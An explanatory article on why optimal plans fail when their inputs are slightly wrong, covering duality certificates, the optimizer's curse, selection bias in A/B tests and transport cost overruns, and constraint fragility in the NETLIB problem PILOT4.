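# Why optimized plans fail when their input assumptions are slightly wrong

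## What does a proof that a plan is optimal establish?

Mathematical optimization is the branch of applied mathematics concerned with finding the best choice under stated limits. Airlines use it to assign crews, grid operators use it to schedule power stations, and manufacturers use it to decide what to produce. A computer receives the problem as a set of numbers and returns a plan, often with a proof that no other plan scores higher. The numbers come from forecasts, measurements, price lists and sometimes guesses. If they are slightly wrong, the plan may earn less than the computed value or be impossible to carry out. This is a practical problem for an overseer, meaning the person or body that must accept, change or reject a plan it did not compute. The problem becomes more common as AI systems take over the computing.

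### A workshop with two products

A workshop makes two products, in amounts x and y, from a limited stock of machine time and labour.

| | Per unit of x | Per unit of y | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings | 30 | 20 | |
| Machine hours | 2 | 1 | 100 |
| Labour hours | 1 | 1 | 80 |

The objective is the quantity to maximize, here 30x + 20y. The constraints are the limits, here 2x + y ≤ 100 for the machines, x + y ≤ 80 for labour, and x, y ≥ 0. A plan is feasible if it satisfies every constraint, and optimal if it is feasible and no other feasible plan has a higher objective. The eight numbers in the table are the inputs, which the optimization takes as given.

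The best plan is x = 20 and y = 60. It uses all 100 machine hours and all 80 labour hours, and it earns 600 + 1,200 = 1,800. The proof takes one line. Multiply each constraint by ten and add the results:

10(2x + y) + 10(x + y) = 30x + 20y ≤ 1,000 + 800 = 1,800.

Any feasible plan obeys both constraints, so it obeys their sum, so it earns at most 1,800. The plan above earns exactly that.

*COS 330*, a set of Princeton lecture notes (Weinberg, 2025), explains how to find the two tens. The machine constraint is multiplied by a weight u and the labour constraint by a weight v. Neither weight can be negative, because a negative multiplier would reverse the inequality. The weighted sum is a ceiling on earnings as long as its coefficient on x is at least 30 (2u + v ≥ 30) and its coefficient on y is at least 20 (u + v ≥ 20). The ceiling is then 100u + 80v, and finding the lowest one is a second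 optimization problem, called the dual of the first. Its solution here is u = v = 10. For linear problems, those whose objective and constraints are weighted sums, the strong duality theorem guarantees that if the best value is finite, some set of weights gives a ceiling exactly equal to it.

So every optimal plan for such a problem has a proof of this kind, which *Linear Optimization Duality* (Iancu, 2025) calls an optimality certificate. An overseer can check one by multiplying and adding, without needing to trust the computer or know how it found the plan.

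The weights also measure how much earnings would rise if a limit were loosened by one unit. With one more machine hour, the workshop could switch to x = 21 and y = 59 and earn 1,810, so an extra hour is worth ten. But this figure assumes that the workshop learns of the change in time to compute a new plan. If a machine breaks down for an hour halfway through the week, the old plan no longer fits, and the workshop can't count on earning the 1,790 that a plan made for 99 hours would have earned.

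The workshop has no spare hour to absorb the breakdown, and this is not a coincidence of the numbers chosen. According to course notes from Duke University, a proof of this type uses only the constraints that the optimal plan meets without slack. In Weinberg's example, a seller of smoothies ends with one banana left over, so the banana constraint gets a weight of zero. In the workshop, both weights are positive, so the plan uses every available hour of both resources.

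### What happens when an input is wrong

Suppose that a unit of x really needs 2.1 machine hours instead of 2. The plan now needs 2.1 × 20 + 60 = 102 hours, the workshop has 100, and it cannot carry the plan out. Yet the proof contains no mistake. It establishes a conditional: if these eight numbers are right, then no plan earns more than 1,800. An x that takes 2.1 hours makes the "if" part false and leaves the conditional true. Checking the algebra a second time, by hand or by machine, will not turn up the error, because the error is in a premise. (Formal guarantees about the plans of AI systems are conditional in the same way.)

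The plan with x = 20 and y = 60 is the nominal plan, meaning it is optimal if every input exactly equals its estimate. Had the workshop known the true figure of 2.1, it would have made about 18.2 units of x and 61.8 of y and earned about 1,782, so the error would have cost it one percent. The damage comes from finding out after committing to the plan. Iancu lists two separate practical questions. The one-line proof answers the first, how good a given feasible plan is, but not the second, how to find a plan that stays feasible when the numbers in a constraint are known only to lie in some range.

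The nominal plan can fail either by breaking a constraint or by delivering less value than promised. If the hours are right but a unit of x earns 27 instead of 30, the workshop can still carry out the plan, but it earns 1,740, which is 60 less than promised. This difference between the value promised for the chosen plan and the value it delivers is called the post-decision disappointment. The plan is still optimal, because no other feasible plan earns more with x at 27. A plan can therefore be optimal both before and after the correction and still deliver less than promised. If x earns only 19, the plan is no longer optimal, because it earns 1,580, while making 80 units of y alone would earn 1,600.

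Errors of equal size in opposite directions cancel out for earnings but not for machine time. If x earns 33, the workshop makes 60 more than planned, and if x earns 27, it makes 60 less. If x takes 1.9 hours, the machines are idle for two hours at the end of the week and earnings stay at 1,800. If x takes 2.1 hours, the plan needs more machine time than the workshop has. Errors in machine time may therefore do harm on average even when overestimates and underestimates are equally common, because the workshop loses from underestimates and gains nothing from overestimates.

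Both failures can occur at once. The survey *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) describes computed solutions that small changes in the inputs render "highly infeasible, suboptimal, or both". Repairing a violated constraint also usually reduces the plan's value. *Robust Optimization* (Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, 2009) gives the example of a drug manufacturer with a budget of $100,000. The optimal plan is to buy 439 kg of a raw material containing 0.02 grams of active agent per kilogram and make about 17,550 packs of a drug, for a profit of $8,820. If the agent content is equally likely to be 2 percent higher or lower than assumed, then half the time there is too little agent for the planned output, and the plan is infeasible. Making 2 percent fewer packs when the content is low fixes this, but it cuts the profit by 21 percent in that case and by 11 percent on average.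 The percentage loss in profit is much larger than the cut in output because the profit is the small difference between roughly $109,000 of sales and $100,000 of costs, so a small fraction of sales is a large fraction of profit.

The manufacturer was lucky to have an obvious repair. Ben-Tal and his co-authors warn that in general no such repair exists, and that a plan may have to be completely reshaped to fit the true numbers. They also note that the traditional practice is to ignore errors of a percent or less and hope they don't matter.

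### Random error

Ben-Tal and colleagues list several sources of error: forecasts of things that do not exist yet, imprecise measurements, and plans that people carry out imprecisely. Imprecise execution has the same effect as a wrong input, because making 21 units of x at 2 hours each takes as much machine time as making 20 units at 2.1. For an overseer, it is more useful to classify errors by whether more data would fix them. This gives three kinds: random error, misspecification, and changes in the world since someone gathered the data.

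Random errors tend to cancel out over many repetitions. Suppose the workshop got its figure of 2 machine hours by timing units of x, and half of all units take 1.9 hours and half take 2.1. The expected value is the average of the possible times, each weighted by its probability. Here it is 0.5 × 1.9 + 0.5 × 2.1 = 2.0 hours. Farnoud explains in a set of course notes that the average over many repetitions will come close to this number, even though no single unit takes exactly 2 hours. The standard deviation measures how far individual values typically lie from the expected value, and is the square root of the average squared distance. Here it is 0.1 hours.

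The workshop doesn't know the expected value, so it estimates it by averaging its timings. JCGM (2008), the international guide to measurement uncertainty, defines the random error of a measurement as its distance from the mean of infinitely many measurements under the same conditions. The average of a finite number of timings is an unbiased estimate of that mean, which means that it may be too high or too low but its expected value is correct. Its standard deviation is that of a single timing divided by the square root of the number of timings. Twenty-five timings bring it down to 0.02 hours and a hundred bring it down to 0.01, so halving it takes four times as many timings. The estimate is unbiased only if it was chosen before the results were seen. The highest of many unbiased estimates tends to be too high, an effect known as the optimizer's curse.

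Averages of many independent measurements tend to follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. The rule of thumb in BYU-Idaho's *The Normal Distribution* is that about 68 percent of values lie within one standard deviation of the mean, 95 percent within two and 99.7 percent within three. With twenty-five timings, the workshop's estimate has about a 95 percent chance of falling between 1.96 and 2.04 hours.

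Even with a perfect estimate of the average time per unit, the plan would sometimes overrun. Twenty units of x take 40 hours on average, and the plan allows exactly 40, so in about four weeks out of ten they take too long. The size of the overrun depends on correlation, the tendency of two quantities to be high together and low together (or, if negative, for one to be high when the other is low). If the units vary independently, slow ones and fast ones largely cancel, and the standard deviation of the total is only 0.45 hours. If a bad batch of metal slows all twenty at once, nothing cancels, so the standard deviation is 2 hours, and every other week the plan needs 102 machine hours. The average time per unit is the same in both cases, so it doesn't reveal the difference.

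Planners also usually know more about an input than its estimate. The prior is the probability that a person assigns to a claim before seeing a piece of evidence, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. Orloff and Bloom (2022), in *Introduction to Statistics*, calculate both for a disease that 0.2 percent of people have and a test that errs 1 percent of the time in either direction. Out of 100,000 people, 200 have the disease, and 198 of them test positive. Of the 99,800 healthy people, 998 also test positive. A positive result therefore raises the probability of disease from a prior of 0.002 to a posterior of 198/1,196, or about 0.166. Most positive results are wrong even though the test is 99 percent accurate, because the disease is so rare. The same arithmetic applies to a surprisingly good figure for a machine or supplier, where the prior depends on how common figures that good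 are among similar machines or suppliers.

### Misspecification

Suppose next that the workshop has to reset its machines when it switches from x to y, and that this takes three hours. The model counts only the hours each unit of x and y takes, so it leaves out the reset, and the plan needs 103 hours even though both per-unit figures are exactly right. This is misspecification, an error in the form of the model. The workshop could time ten thousand more units, arrive at 2.000 hours with great confidence, and still overrun by three hours. More timing wouldn't correct for a stopwatch that runs slow either. JCGM calls the stopwatch's effect systematic error, the part of measurement error that would remain after infinitely many measurements.

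Statisticians use a narrower definition. In *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (Lan, Liao and colleagues, 2025), a model is a family of probability distributions, such as all the normal ones. It is well-specified if the true distribution belongs to the family and misspecified if not. Lan, Liao and colleagues consider well-specified models rare in reality, so they focus on how large the misspecification is. They compared, among other methods, fitting a model to the data and then optimizing with it, and optimizing directly against the raw data. When misspecification is small relative to the noise in the data, fitting a model first gives better decisions, because the model smooths out the noise. When misspecification is large relative to the noise, using the raw data gives better decisions. When the two are of similar size, using the raw data gives less bias but more variance,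 and neither method is better in general. Analysts seldom know how wrong their model is, so they cannot be sure which method to prefer.

### A world that has changed

The third kind of error can occur even with plentiful data and a model of the right form, because the data describe the past and the workshop will carry out its plan in the future. *Generative Models for Decision-Making under Distributional Shift* (Cheng, Zhu and Xie, 2026) distinguishes the nominal distribution, which historical data reveal, from the deployment distribution, which governs what happens when someone uses the decision. Its example is a shop choosing how much to stock. If each unsold item costs h and each missed sale costs b, the best stock level covers demand on a fraction b/(b + h) of days.

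With h = 1 and b = 3, the shop should stock enough to cover demand on 75 percent of days. If past demand followed a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, that means stocking about 113 items. If average demand then rises by 30 and the shop still stocks 113, it will run out on about 80 percent of days instead of the 25 percent it expected. A longer record of the old demand would only have made the shop more confident in the wrong stock level.

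Cheng and colleagues list several sources of such gaps. A firm may enter a new region, season or market, or conditions such as the weather may differ from those in the record. In another of their cases, the distribution arises from the behaviour of many interacting parties, so the planners themselves can change it. If every workshop in town reads the same price list and shifts its production towards y, the price of y will fall. If it falls from 20 to 17, the plan brings in 1,620 instead of the expected 1,800.

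## Why does the best-looking plan tend to deliver less than it promised?

Suppose that a unit of x truly earns the workshop 20, the same as a unit of y, but the workshop has to rely on an unbiased estimate that is equally likely to be 15 or 25. If the estimate is 15, the best plan is to make 80 units of y and no x, and the workshop earns the 1,600 it expected. If the estimate is 25, the best plan is to make 20 units of x and 60 of y, and the workshop expects 1,700 but earns 1,600. The average shortfall is 50. The errors don't cancel out because the plan includes x only when its value is overestimated, so only overestimates affect the expected total.

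Smith and Winkler proved in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) that when people rank options by imperfect estimates and take the top one, they should expect it to deliver less than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. They called this effect the optimizer's curse.

### The proof

Smith and Winkler define the true value of option i, μ(i), as the figure an analyst would reach with unlimited time, money and computing power. V(i) is the option's estimated value. In their illustration, V(i) comes from a consultant's study that costs $50,000, while finding μ(i) might cost millions. The estimates are unbiased, so the expected value of V(i) is μ(i).

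Let b be the option that is truly best, and c the option that the decision-maker chooses because its estimate is highest. Then

V(c) − μ(c) ≥ V(c) − μ(b) ≥ V(b) − μ(b).

The first step holds because no option is truly worth more than b, so μ(c) is at most μ(b). The second holds because no option has a higher estimate than c, so V(c) is at least V(b). The left-hand side is the disappointment, and the right-hand side is the error in the estimate for b. That error averages zero because b is the same option however the estimates turn out, so the expected disappointment cannot be negative.

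The proof, as set out in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019), assumes very little. The errors need not be normally distributed or independent, and some estimates may be more reliable than others. Expected disappointment is zero only if the truly best option is certain to have the highest estimate; otherwise it is positive.

The theorem also covers plans like the workshop's. The estimated value of a fixed plan is a weighted sum of estimated earnings per unit, so if those estimates are unbiased, the estimated value of the plan is unbiased too. Only the plan that the computer picks as the best has a promise that is too high on average. (This applies to errors in the objective, not to errors in the constraints.)

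### How large the disappointment is

The size of the disappointment depends on how many options there are, how far apart their true values are, and how much of the error in their estimates is shared. Smith and Winkler begin with options that have equal true values and independent, normally distributed errors. The table gives the expected disappointment in standard deviations of a single estimate.

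| Number of options | Expected disappointment |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

These figures follow from the rule that the chance of all n estimates falling below some level is the chance of one doing so, raised to the power n. A single estimate has an 84 percent chance of being less than one standard deviation too high. The chance that all ten are is 0.84 to the power 10, or about 18 percent, so the highest of ten is more than one standard deviation too high about 82 percent of the time.

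Suppose the workshop is considering ten new product lines, each of which would earn 1,800 a week, and its estimates have a standard deviation of 100. The highest estimate will average 1,954. With a thousand product lines it will average 2,124, but the workshop will still earn 1,800 from whichever line it picks. The highest estimate keeps rising as the list grows, though more and more slowly, and going from 100 options to 1,000 adds only 0.73 standard deviations. A longer search therefore makes the highest estimate less believable, which matters when an AI system does the searching.

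Error that all the options share does not add to the expected disappointment. In an example from Smith and Winkler, two options have equal true values, and each estimate is equally likely to be 100 too high or 100 too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high three times in four, and the decision-maker picks an option whose estimate is too high. The average disappointment is 0.75 × 100 − 0.25 × 100 = 50. If the errors are always the same, both estimates are too high half the time and too low half the time, so the average disappointment is zero. If the errors are always opposite, one estimate is too high every time, so the disappointment is always 100.

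Real estimates usually share some error. Smith and Winkler mention rival plans for developing an oil field, which may all rely on the same estimate of how much oil it holds. If three quarters of the error variance (the square of the standard deviation) is common to all the options, the rest has half the original standard deviation, and the expected disappointment with ten options falls from 1.54 to 0.77. The shared error can still ruin the company, because every plan will disappoint if the field holds less oil than estimated. But the field is as likely to hold more oil than estimated as less, however many plans the company compares.

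The disappointment also shrinks as the true values move apart, because the option with the highest estimate is then usually the best one. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with equal gaps between their true values, again measured in standard deviations of one estimate.

| Gap between neighbouring options | Expected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
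| 0.4 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The disappointment figures come from Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to their original paper. The original figures are much too low (0.22 at a gap of 1, for example) but still appear elsewhere, including in Ben-Haim's notes. In the corrected figures, disappointment remains substantial even when the decision-maker picks the best option about three times in four.

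### Oil leases and earlier versions of the idea

Economists already knew a close relative of the optimizer's curse, the winner's curse in auctions. In 1971 three petroleum engineers, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, used it to explain why oil companies were earning poor returns on offshore leases they had won by competitive bidding. Each company estimates how much oil a tract holds and bids accordingly, and the highest bidder wins the lease. *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* (Eliasson and Fosgerau, 2013) describes the general case, in which the item is worth the same to every bidder, so the highest bidder tends to be the one who overestimated its value most, and on average pays more than it is worth. If a lease is worth $10 million and ten companies bid their own unbiased estimates, with a standard deviation of $2 million, the winner pays about $13.1 million on average.

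The arithmetic in an auction is the same as for the ten product lines, except that many people estimate one item, rather than one person estimating many as in the optimizer's curse. A bidder can overpay without having compared any options. The remedy is to bid below one's estimate, and further below it when there are more rivals.

Keith Brown argued in 1974 that the revenue estimates for the investment projects a firm accepts will look biased afterwards, even if its forecasters had no bias. In 1984 Harrison and March wrote about "postdecision surprise", the value delivered minus the value estimated, which is negative when a plan disappoints. Smith and Winkler adopted that term and named the effect "the optimizer's curse". The statistician Andrew Gelman, with Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu, independently worked out much the same thing for decision trees, in which a choice follows each of several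 chance events. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, recalls that their paper, "Evaluation of multilevel decision trees", came out a year after Smith and Winkler's and has been cited three times, which he blames partly on its title.

### A disappointing choice can still be the right one

It is tempting to conclude that someone who is regularly disappointed must be choosing badly. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, separate the two. Regret, in their sense, is the true value of the best option minus the true value of the chosen one, so it measures how much better the decision-maker could have done. (Ben-Haim uses the same word for disappointment.) The two quantities are linked by an identity:

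disappointment = (promise − true value of the best option) + regret.

Suppose option A is truly worth 100 and option B 95, but the estimates are 98 for A and 107 for B. The decision-maker chooses B, expects 107 and gets 95, a disappointment of 12. Of that, 5 is regret, because A would have delivered 100, and the other 7 is the amount by which B's estimate exceeded the true value of the better option. If both options were truly worth 95, the same estimates would still lead to a disappointment of 12, but no regret. If the true values were 100 and 95 again but the estimates were 90 for A and 95 for B, there would be no disappointment, but the regret would be 5 because the decision-maker would still choose B.

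With three options and a gap of 2, the decision-maker chooses wrongly about 8 percent of the time. Nearly every wrong choice yields 2 less than the best option, so expected regret is about 0.16. Expected disappointment is 0.21, and the remaining 0.05 is the average amount by which the promise exceeds the best option's true value. The 2006 paper printed 0.05 as the whole disappointment at this gap, so the faulty simulation seems to have compared the promise with the true value of the best option instead of the chosen one.

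Choosing the option with the highest estimate is often the best anyone can do. Regret depends only on which option someone picks, so lowering every estimate by the same amount doesn't change it. In simulated experiments with two treatments that truly differed, Berman and colleagues found that picking by the uncorrected estimates was the best way to keep regret low. Gelman likewise notes that the choices in his decision trees are sound and only the valuation is too optimistic.

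Choosing the option with the highest estimate can bring a large gain even when half of the apparent gain is illusory. Suppose the true values of 100 options vary with a standard deviation of 1, and each is estimated with an independent error that also has a standard deviation of 1. On average, the top-ranked option appears to be worth 3.55 more than the mean option but is actually worth 1.77 more. That is well short of the estimate, but still far better than picking at random.

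An inflated promise does harm when someone compares it with a figure that did not go through the same selection. Suppose the workshop's current product line reliably earns 1,900 a week, and the ten alternatives would each truly earn 1,800. The highest of the ten estimates will exceed 1,900 about 82 percent of the time, and the workshop will then switch and lose 100 a week. Berman and colleagues discuss the same problem in what marketers call champion-challenger tests, where a company decides whether the best of several new versions beats a well-tested existing one by enough to cover the cost of switching. A budget or a loan based on the promise carries the same risk. If some estimates are much less reliable than others, the ranking can also be misleading.

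### Evidence from online experiments

Some of the clearest measurements of the effect come from internet companies. In an A/B test, a company shows a new feature to one random group of users and the old version to another, then compares the results. It launches the features that did best. Randomization makes the estimate for each feature unbiased, so if the launched features fall short of their estimates, the cause is probably selection.

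Deng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On Post-selection Inference in A/B Testing*, checked this on 1,026 real experiments by one product team. They randomly split the users in each experiment into two halves, A and B, and treated each half as a separate experiment. They then selected the 168 experiments with a p-value below 0.1 in half A, meaning that a change with no effect would produce a difference that large less than one time in ten. If none of the 1,026 changes had any effect, about 103 would have passed this test by luck. Half B played no part in the selection, so its estimates were still unbiased, and they were closer to zero on average than those from half A. The gap was wider in experiments with fewer than twenty million users, which are noisier, and it mattered least for the largest effects.

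Deng and colleagues also simulated experiments to see how selection affects confidence intervals. A 95 percent confidence interval is a range calculated so that, over many experiments, it contains the true value 95 percent of the time. In one simulation, the intervals did so across all the experiments, but among experiments with a p-value below 0.01, only 71 percent of the intervals contained the true value. So an overseer can't rely on the error bars that come with a winning option, because they don't account for the selection.

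The overstatement becomes more serious when a company adds up the measured gains from the features it launched. Ordinary random errors largely cancel in a sum, but these errors are mostly upward, because many of the features were launched on the strength of a lucky result. *Winner's Curse* (Lee and Shen, 2018) calculates the expected overstatement for a group of launched features and subtracts it from their total. As Deng and colleagues note, the correction applies to the total and not to any single feature.

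*Overcoming the Winner's Curse* (Kessler 2024) derives the overstatement for one feature and then estimates it for Amazon. Suppose a company launches every feature whose estimated effect is more than 1.96 standard deviations above zero. A feature with no effect passes one time in forty, and when it does, its estimate averages 2.34 standard deviations, all of it error. If the true effect is 2 standard deviations, the estimates that pass are too high by an average of 0.77 standard deviations, and if it is 4, by only 0.05. The bias therefore depends heavily on how many of the tested features have almost no effect. Deng and colleagues report that for a mature product, a measure such as revenue may show no sign of change in 70 to 80 percent of experiments.

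Kessler added up the raw estimates for all the features launched from Amazon's 2023 tests, then applied shrinkage, which moves each estimate toward the average of comparable cases. The total fell by nearly 60 percent. One product group kept 58 percent of its apparent contribution and another kept 20 percent, so a manager who set budgets by the raw figures would have favoured the wrong teams.

The 60 percent figure is less direct evidence than the split experiments because Kessler did not measure the launched features again. He assumed that true effects follow a normal distribution whose mean and spread he could estimate, and that features do not affect one another. In his simulations, the discounted total was closer to the truth than the raw total under most wrong assumptions, but not when true effects varied more than twice as much as the company assumed. Repeating the experiments would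 avoid these assumptions, but *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) describes large-scale replication as prohibitively expensive.

### The dispute over infrastructure

Railways and roads also tend to deliver much less than their planners promised, but here the cause is disputed. The people who make the estimates often want the project to go ahead, so they may have exaggerated deliberately rather than made an honest mistake.

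*Survival of the Un-fittest* (Flyvbjerg 2013, first published in 2009) reports on 258 transport projects in 20 countries. On average, rail projects cost 44.7 percent more than estimated, bridges and tunnels 33.8 percent more, and roads 20.4 percent more. Nine in ten projects went over budget, and the overruns did not shrink over the 70 years of data. In a separate set of 208 projects, rail lines carried about half the passengers forecast, while roads carried 9.5 percent more traffic than forecast. A later, larger data set that Flyvbjerg compiled with Dirk Bester gives similar average overruns of 40 percent for rail and 24 percent for roads, according to Reason Foundation's *Examining the causes of cost overruns on rail and road projects*.

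Flyvbjerg considers three explanations. The first is honest technical error, which he rejects because such errors should scatter around zero, and because forecasts should have improved over 70 years as data and methods got better. The second is unconscious optimism, which fits the direction of the errors, but he doubts that a whole profession would fail to learn from the same mistake for decades. He concludes that the main cause is the third, strategic misrepresentation: promoters understate costs and overstate benefits because the projects that look best on paper get funded. A planner who had worked on large British transport projects said in an interview, "You will often as a planner know the real costs", but explained that it was hard to pass them on because high costs reduced the chance of national funding. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2009), which Flyvbjerg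 wrote with two colleagues, gives optimism a larger role alongside misrepresentation.

The first step of this argument is weak because honest errors should scatter around zero across all proposed projects, while Flyvbjerg's data come only from projects that somebody chose to build. If a government picks the cheapest-looking of ten equally costly projects, and each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, the chance that the chosen project stays within its estimate is one in 1,024. Eliasson and Fosgerau prove more generally that if forecasts are unbiased across all proposals and a more favorable forecast makes approval more likely, the approved projects will fall short of their forecasts on average, even if politics and chance also influence the decision.

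Selection can also explain why forecasters fail to learn. They see the final cost only of projects that go ahead. Proposals whose costs they overestimated mostly go unbuilt, so they never discover those errors.

Eliasson and Fosgerau tested whether the effect is large enough to matter, using the 461 road and rail investments considered for Sweden's 2010–2021 transport plan. They treated the official costs and benefits as the true values, added random errors to them, and selected the 100 projects with the highest apparent ratio of benefits to costs. When the errors had a standard deviation of 30 percent, the selected projects had cost overruns and benefit shortfalls of about 15 percent each. With a standard deviation of 50 percent, both rose to about 30 percent. In another run, they repeated the list ten times, set the errors at 40 percent, and selected one project in ten. The estimated costs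 of the selected projects were then almost 40 percent too low. They cite a review of 21 studies of real projects, in which average overruns ranged from zero to 50 percent.

So selection alone can produce overruns of the size Flyvbjerg reports, though for rail it takes large errors and strict selection. Eliasson and Fosgerau say they have refuted Flyvbjerg's argument but not his conclusion, and they accept that there is substantial evidence of deliberate deception. They reject his view that such estimation errors make cost-benefit analysis useless. In their simulations, the selected projects had much better true ratios than randomly chosen projects, even with large errors. A government that responds to overruns by demanding a higher ratio will get better projects on average, but those projects will fall further short of their estimates, because a stricter test selects more strongly for lucky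 estimates.

Selection can only have this effect if forecasts influence decisions, and the studies that Eliasson and Fosgerau cite disagree about whether benefit-cost ratios do. Eliasson and Fosgerau answer that costs almost always matter, because money is scarce, and that planners drop many ideas based on rough figures before anyone publishes an estimate. That is plausible for costs, but it is less clear that selection explains why rail forecasts far exceeded actual traffic while road forecasts did not, unless forecasters made larger errors for rail or governments paid more attention to the rail figures.

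### Evidence that would tell the explanations apart

The most informative evidence would come from the rejected projects. If forecasts are unbiased over all proposals and the accepted projects' cost estimates are too low, then the rejected projects' estimates must be too high on average. If optimism or misrepresentation were the cause, the rejected projects' estimates would also be too low, since their promoters hoped to win too. Rejected projects are not built, so their actual costs are unknown, but engineers with no stake in the outcome could re-estimate a random sample of accepted and rejected proposals without seeing the original figures.

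Eliasson and Fosgerau suggest a test that requires data only from completed projects. When errors add to true values, selection implies that the projects with the lowest true payoffs were the most overestimated, because a poor project is unlikely to be chosen unless chance greatly inflates its estimate. But dishonest promoters could produce the same pattern, since they would have to exaggerate a poor project's payoff more to get it approved.

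In 1990 Don Pickrell published an exposé of cost overruns on American transit projects. Overruns on American light rail then fell to an average of zero, according to Pedestrian Observations' *Do Costs Run Over or Are They Underestimated?* (2021). Embarrassing forecasters changes their incentives, but it would not remove a pure selection effect unless their estimates became much more accurate or competition for funds became less strict. The fall therefore suggests that optimism or misrepresentation had caused a good part of the earlier overruns. This is only one case, though, and estimating methods may have improved at the same time.

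The interviews show that some planners knowingly submit figures that are too low, but they can't show how much of the 45 percent average overrun comes from this. To measure that, someone would have to compare the figures planners submitted with the ones they privately believed, across a whole set of projects.

A project can also exceed an accurate estimate because its scope changed after the estimate was made. TransportXtra's *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns* reports that Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, two critics of Flyvbjerg, contrast his account with one in which overruns come from changes in scope between a project's conception and its completion. For example, a line that gains two stations costs more than the estimate for the line without them. The estimated cost of the Grand Paris Express, a set of new metro lines around Paris, rose from €22.6 billion in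 2012 to €35.6 billion by 2021. Pedestrian Observations raises the related question of whether the project was always going to cost that much or avoidable planning failures drove the cost up. Researchers can separate these explanations by following every project from its first appearance in a plan and recording what each change added to the cost. Including planned projects that were never finished also reduces the selection problem.

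Several of these causes probably operate at once, and selection makes the others worse. If promoters exaggerate by different amounts, ranking projects by promised value favours those whose promoters exaggerate most, just as it favours those whose honest errors happen to make them look best. Flyvbjerg's title refers to this effect. Even if auditors removed every deliberate understatement from a list of proposals, the top-ranked project would still tend to cost more than its estimate.

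## When does a tiny input error make an optimal plan fail outright?

A plan affected by the optimizer's curse is worth less than promised, but people can usually still carry it out. A broken constraint can make a plan impossible to carry out, and the error responsible may seem too small to be worth checking. The best-known case is PILOT4, a linear problem with 1,000 variables and 410 constraints from NETLIB, a public library of test problems. *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2000) tested 90 problems, including PILOT4, to find out how often small errors ruin optimal plans.

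### One constraint in PILOT4

Constraint 372 requires a weighted sum of the plan's variables to be at least 23.387405. Most of the weights are numbers like 8.598819. Ben-Tal and colleagues reason that such figures describe technologies or forecasts, and that nobody knows them to more than three or four digits. One weight is exactly 1, which probably reflects the structure of the problem, so they treat it as certain. These are the terms that are not zero in the optimal plan:

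| Weight | Amount in the plan | Product |
|---|---|---|
| −8.598819 | 6,240.49 | −53,660.8 |
| −1.712592 | 14,250.00 | −24,404.4 |
| −0.401597 | 25,910.01 | −10,405.4 |
| −1.88789 | 3,624.61 | −6,842.9 |
| −0.031883 | 174,397.04 | −5,560.3 |
| −15.79081 | 255.61 | −4,036.3 |
| −1.362417 | 18.20 | −24.8 |
| 1 (exact) | 104,958.32 | 104,958.3 |

The seven uncertain products add up to about −104,935. Adding the exact term of 104,958 leaves the 23.4 that the constraint requires. If all seven weights are really 0.1 percent larger in size, the sum falls by 104.9 to −81.5, a shortfall of about 450 percent of the required amount. The first weight alone can cause about half of this shortfall. If it is 8.6074 instead of 8.5988, the plan falls short by 53.7, more than twice the requirement.

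It would be bad luck for all seven errors to point the same way, so Ben-Tal and colleagues also drew 1,000 sets of independent random errors of up to 0.1 percent. The plan broke the constraint in half of them, and in 18 percent it fell short by more than 150 percent of the requirement. They give the mean violation as 125 percent, which fits their other figures only as an average over the draws that broke the constraint. Independence helps less than one might expect here, because a single product makes up half of the uncertain total. (A 2002 paper by Ben-Tal and colleagues attributes the 450 percent violation to errors of 0.01 percent, but the products in the table show that it takes 0.1 percent.)

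Expressing a shortfall as a percentage of a number as small as 23.4 can exaggerate its size. The worst shortfall is only a tenth of a percent of the amounts that the constraint adds and subtracts. Whether that shortfall matters depends on what the constraint represents. If 23.4 were the power left for a town after a plant had met its own needs, the worst shortfall would leave the town with none.

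### Why the constraint breaks so often and by so much

Unless every plan is equally good, an optimal plan for a linear problem meets at least one constraint with no slack. If it had slack in all of them, a small change could still improve it. A constraint with no slack is called binding, and an error that is equally likely to go either way breaks it about half the time. If five binding constraints have independent errors of this kind, the plan satisfies all five only one time in 32. Better measurement makes the violations smaller but no less likely. An error of one part in a million breaks a binding constraint as often as an error of ten percent.

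The size of the violation depends on how much the constraint's terms cancel each other. The workshop's machine constraint adds 40 hours for x to 60 hours for y and compares the total with 100, so errors of 0.1 percent in the hours per unit cause an overrun of at most 0.1 hours. In PILOT4, the uncertain terms are about 4,500 times as large as the amount that must remain after they cancel, so the same errors cause a violation about 4,500 times as large relative to the limit. Anyone with the plan and the constraint can calculate this ratio. The drug manufacturer's profit was sensitive for the same reason.

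In the NETLIB study, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski had to guess which coefficients were uncertain. They treated all coefficients in equality constraints and all simple fractions (with a denominator of at most 100) as exact, and applied random errors of 0.01 percent to the rest. In 13 of the 90 problems, the optimal plan then violated some constraint by more than 50 percent of its right-hand side, and in six of those by more than 100 percent. The worst violation, in PILOT4, was 210,000 percent. It must have been in a constraint other than 372, since errors of 0.01 percent can shift constraint 372 by at most 45 percent.

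Most of the plans passed this test, but the test was lenient, because a violation of 5 percent can also stop a project. The 13 plans that failed had gained little by being fragile, since plans protected against errors ten times as large gave up less than 1 percent of the objective.

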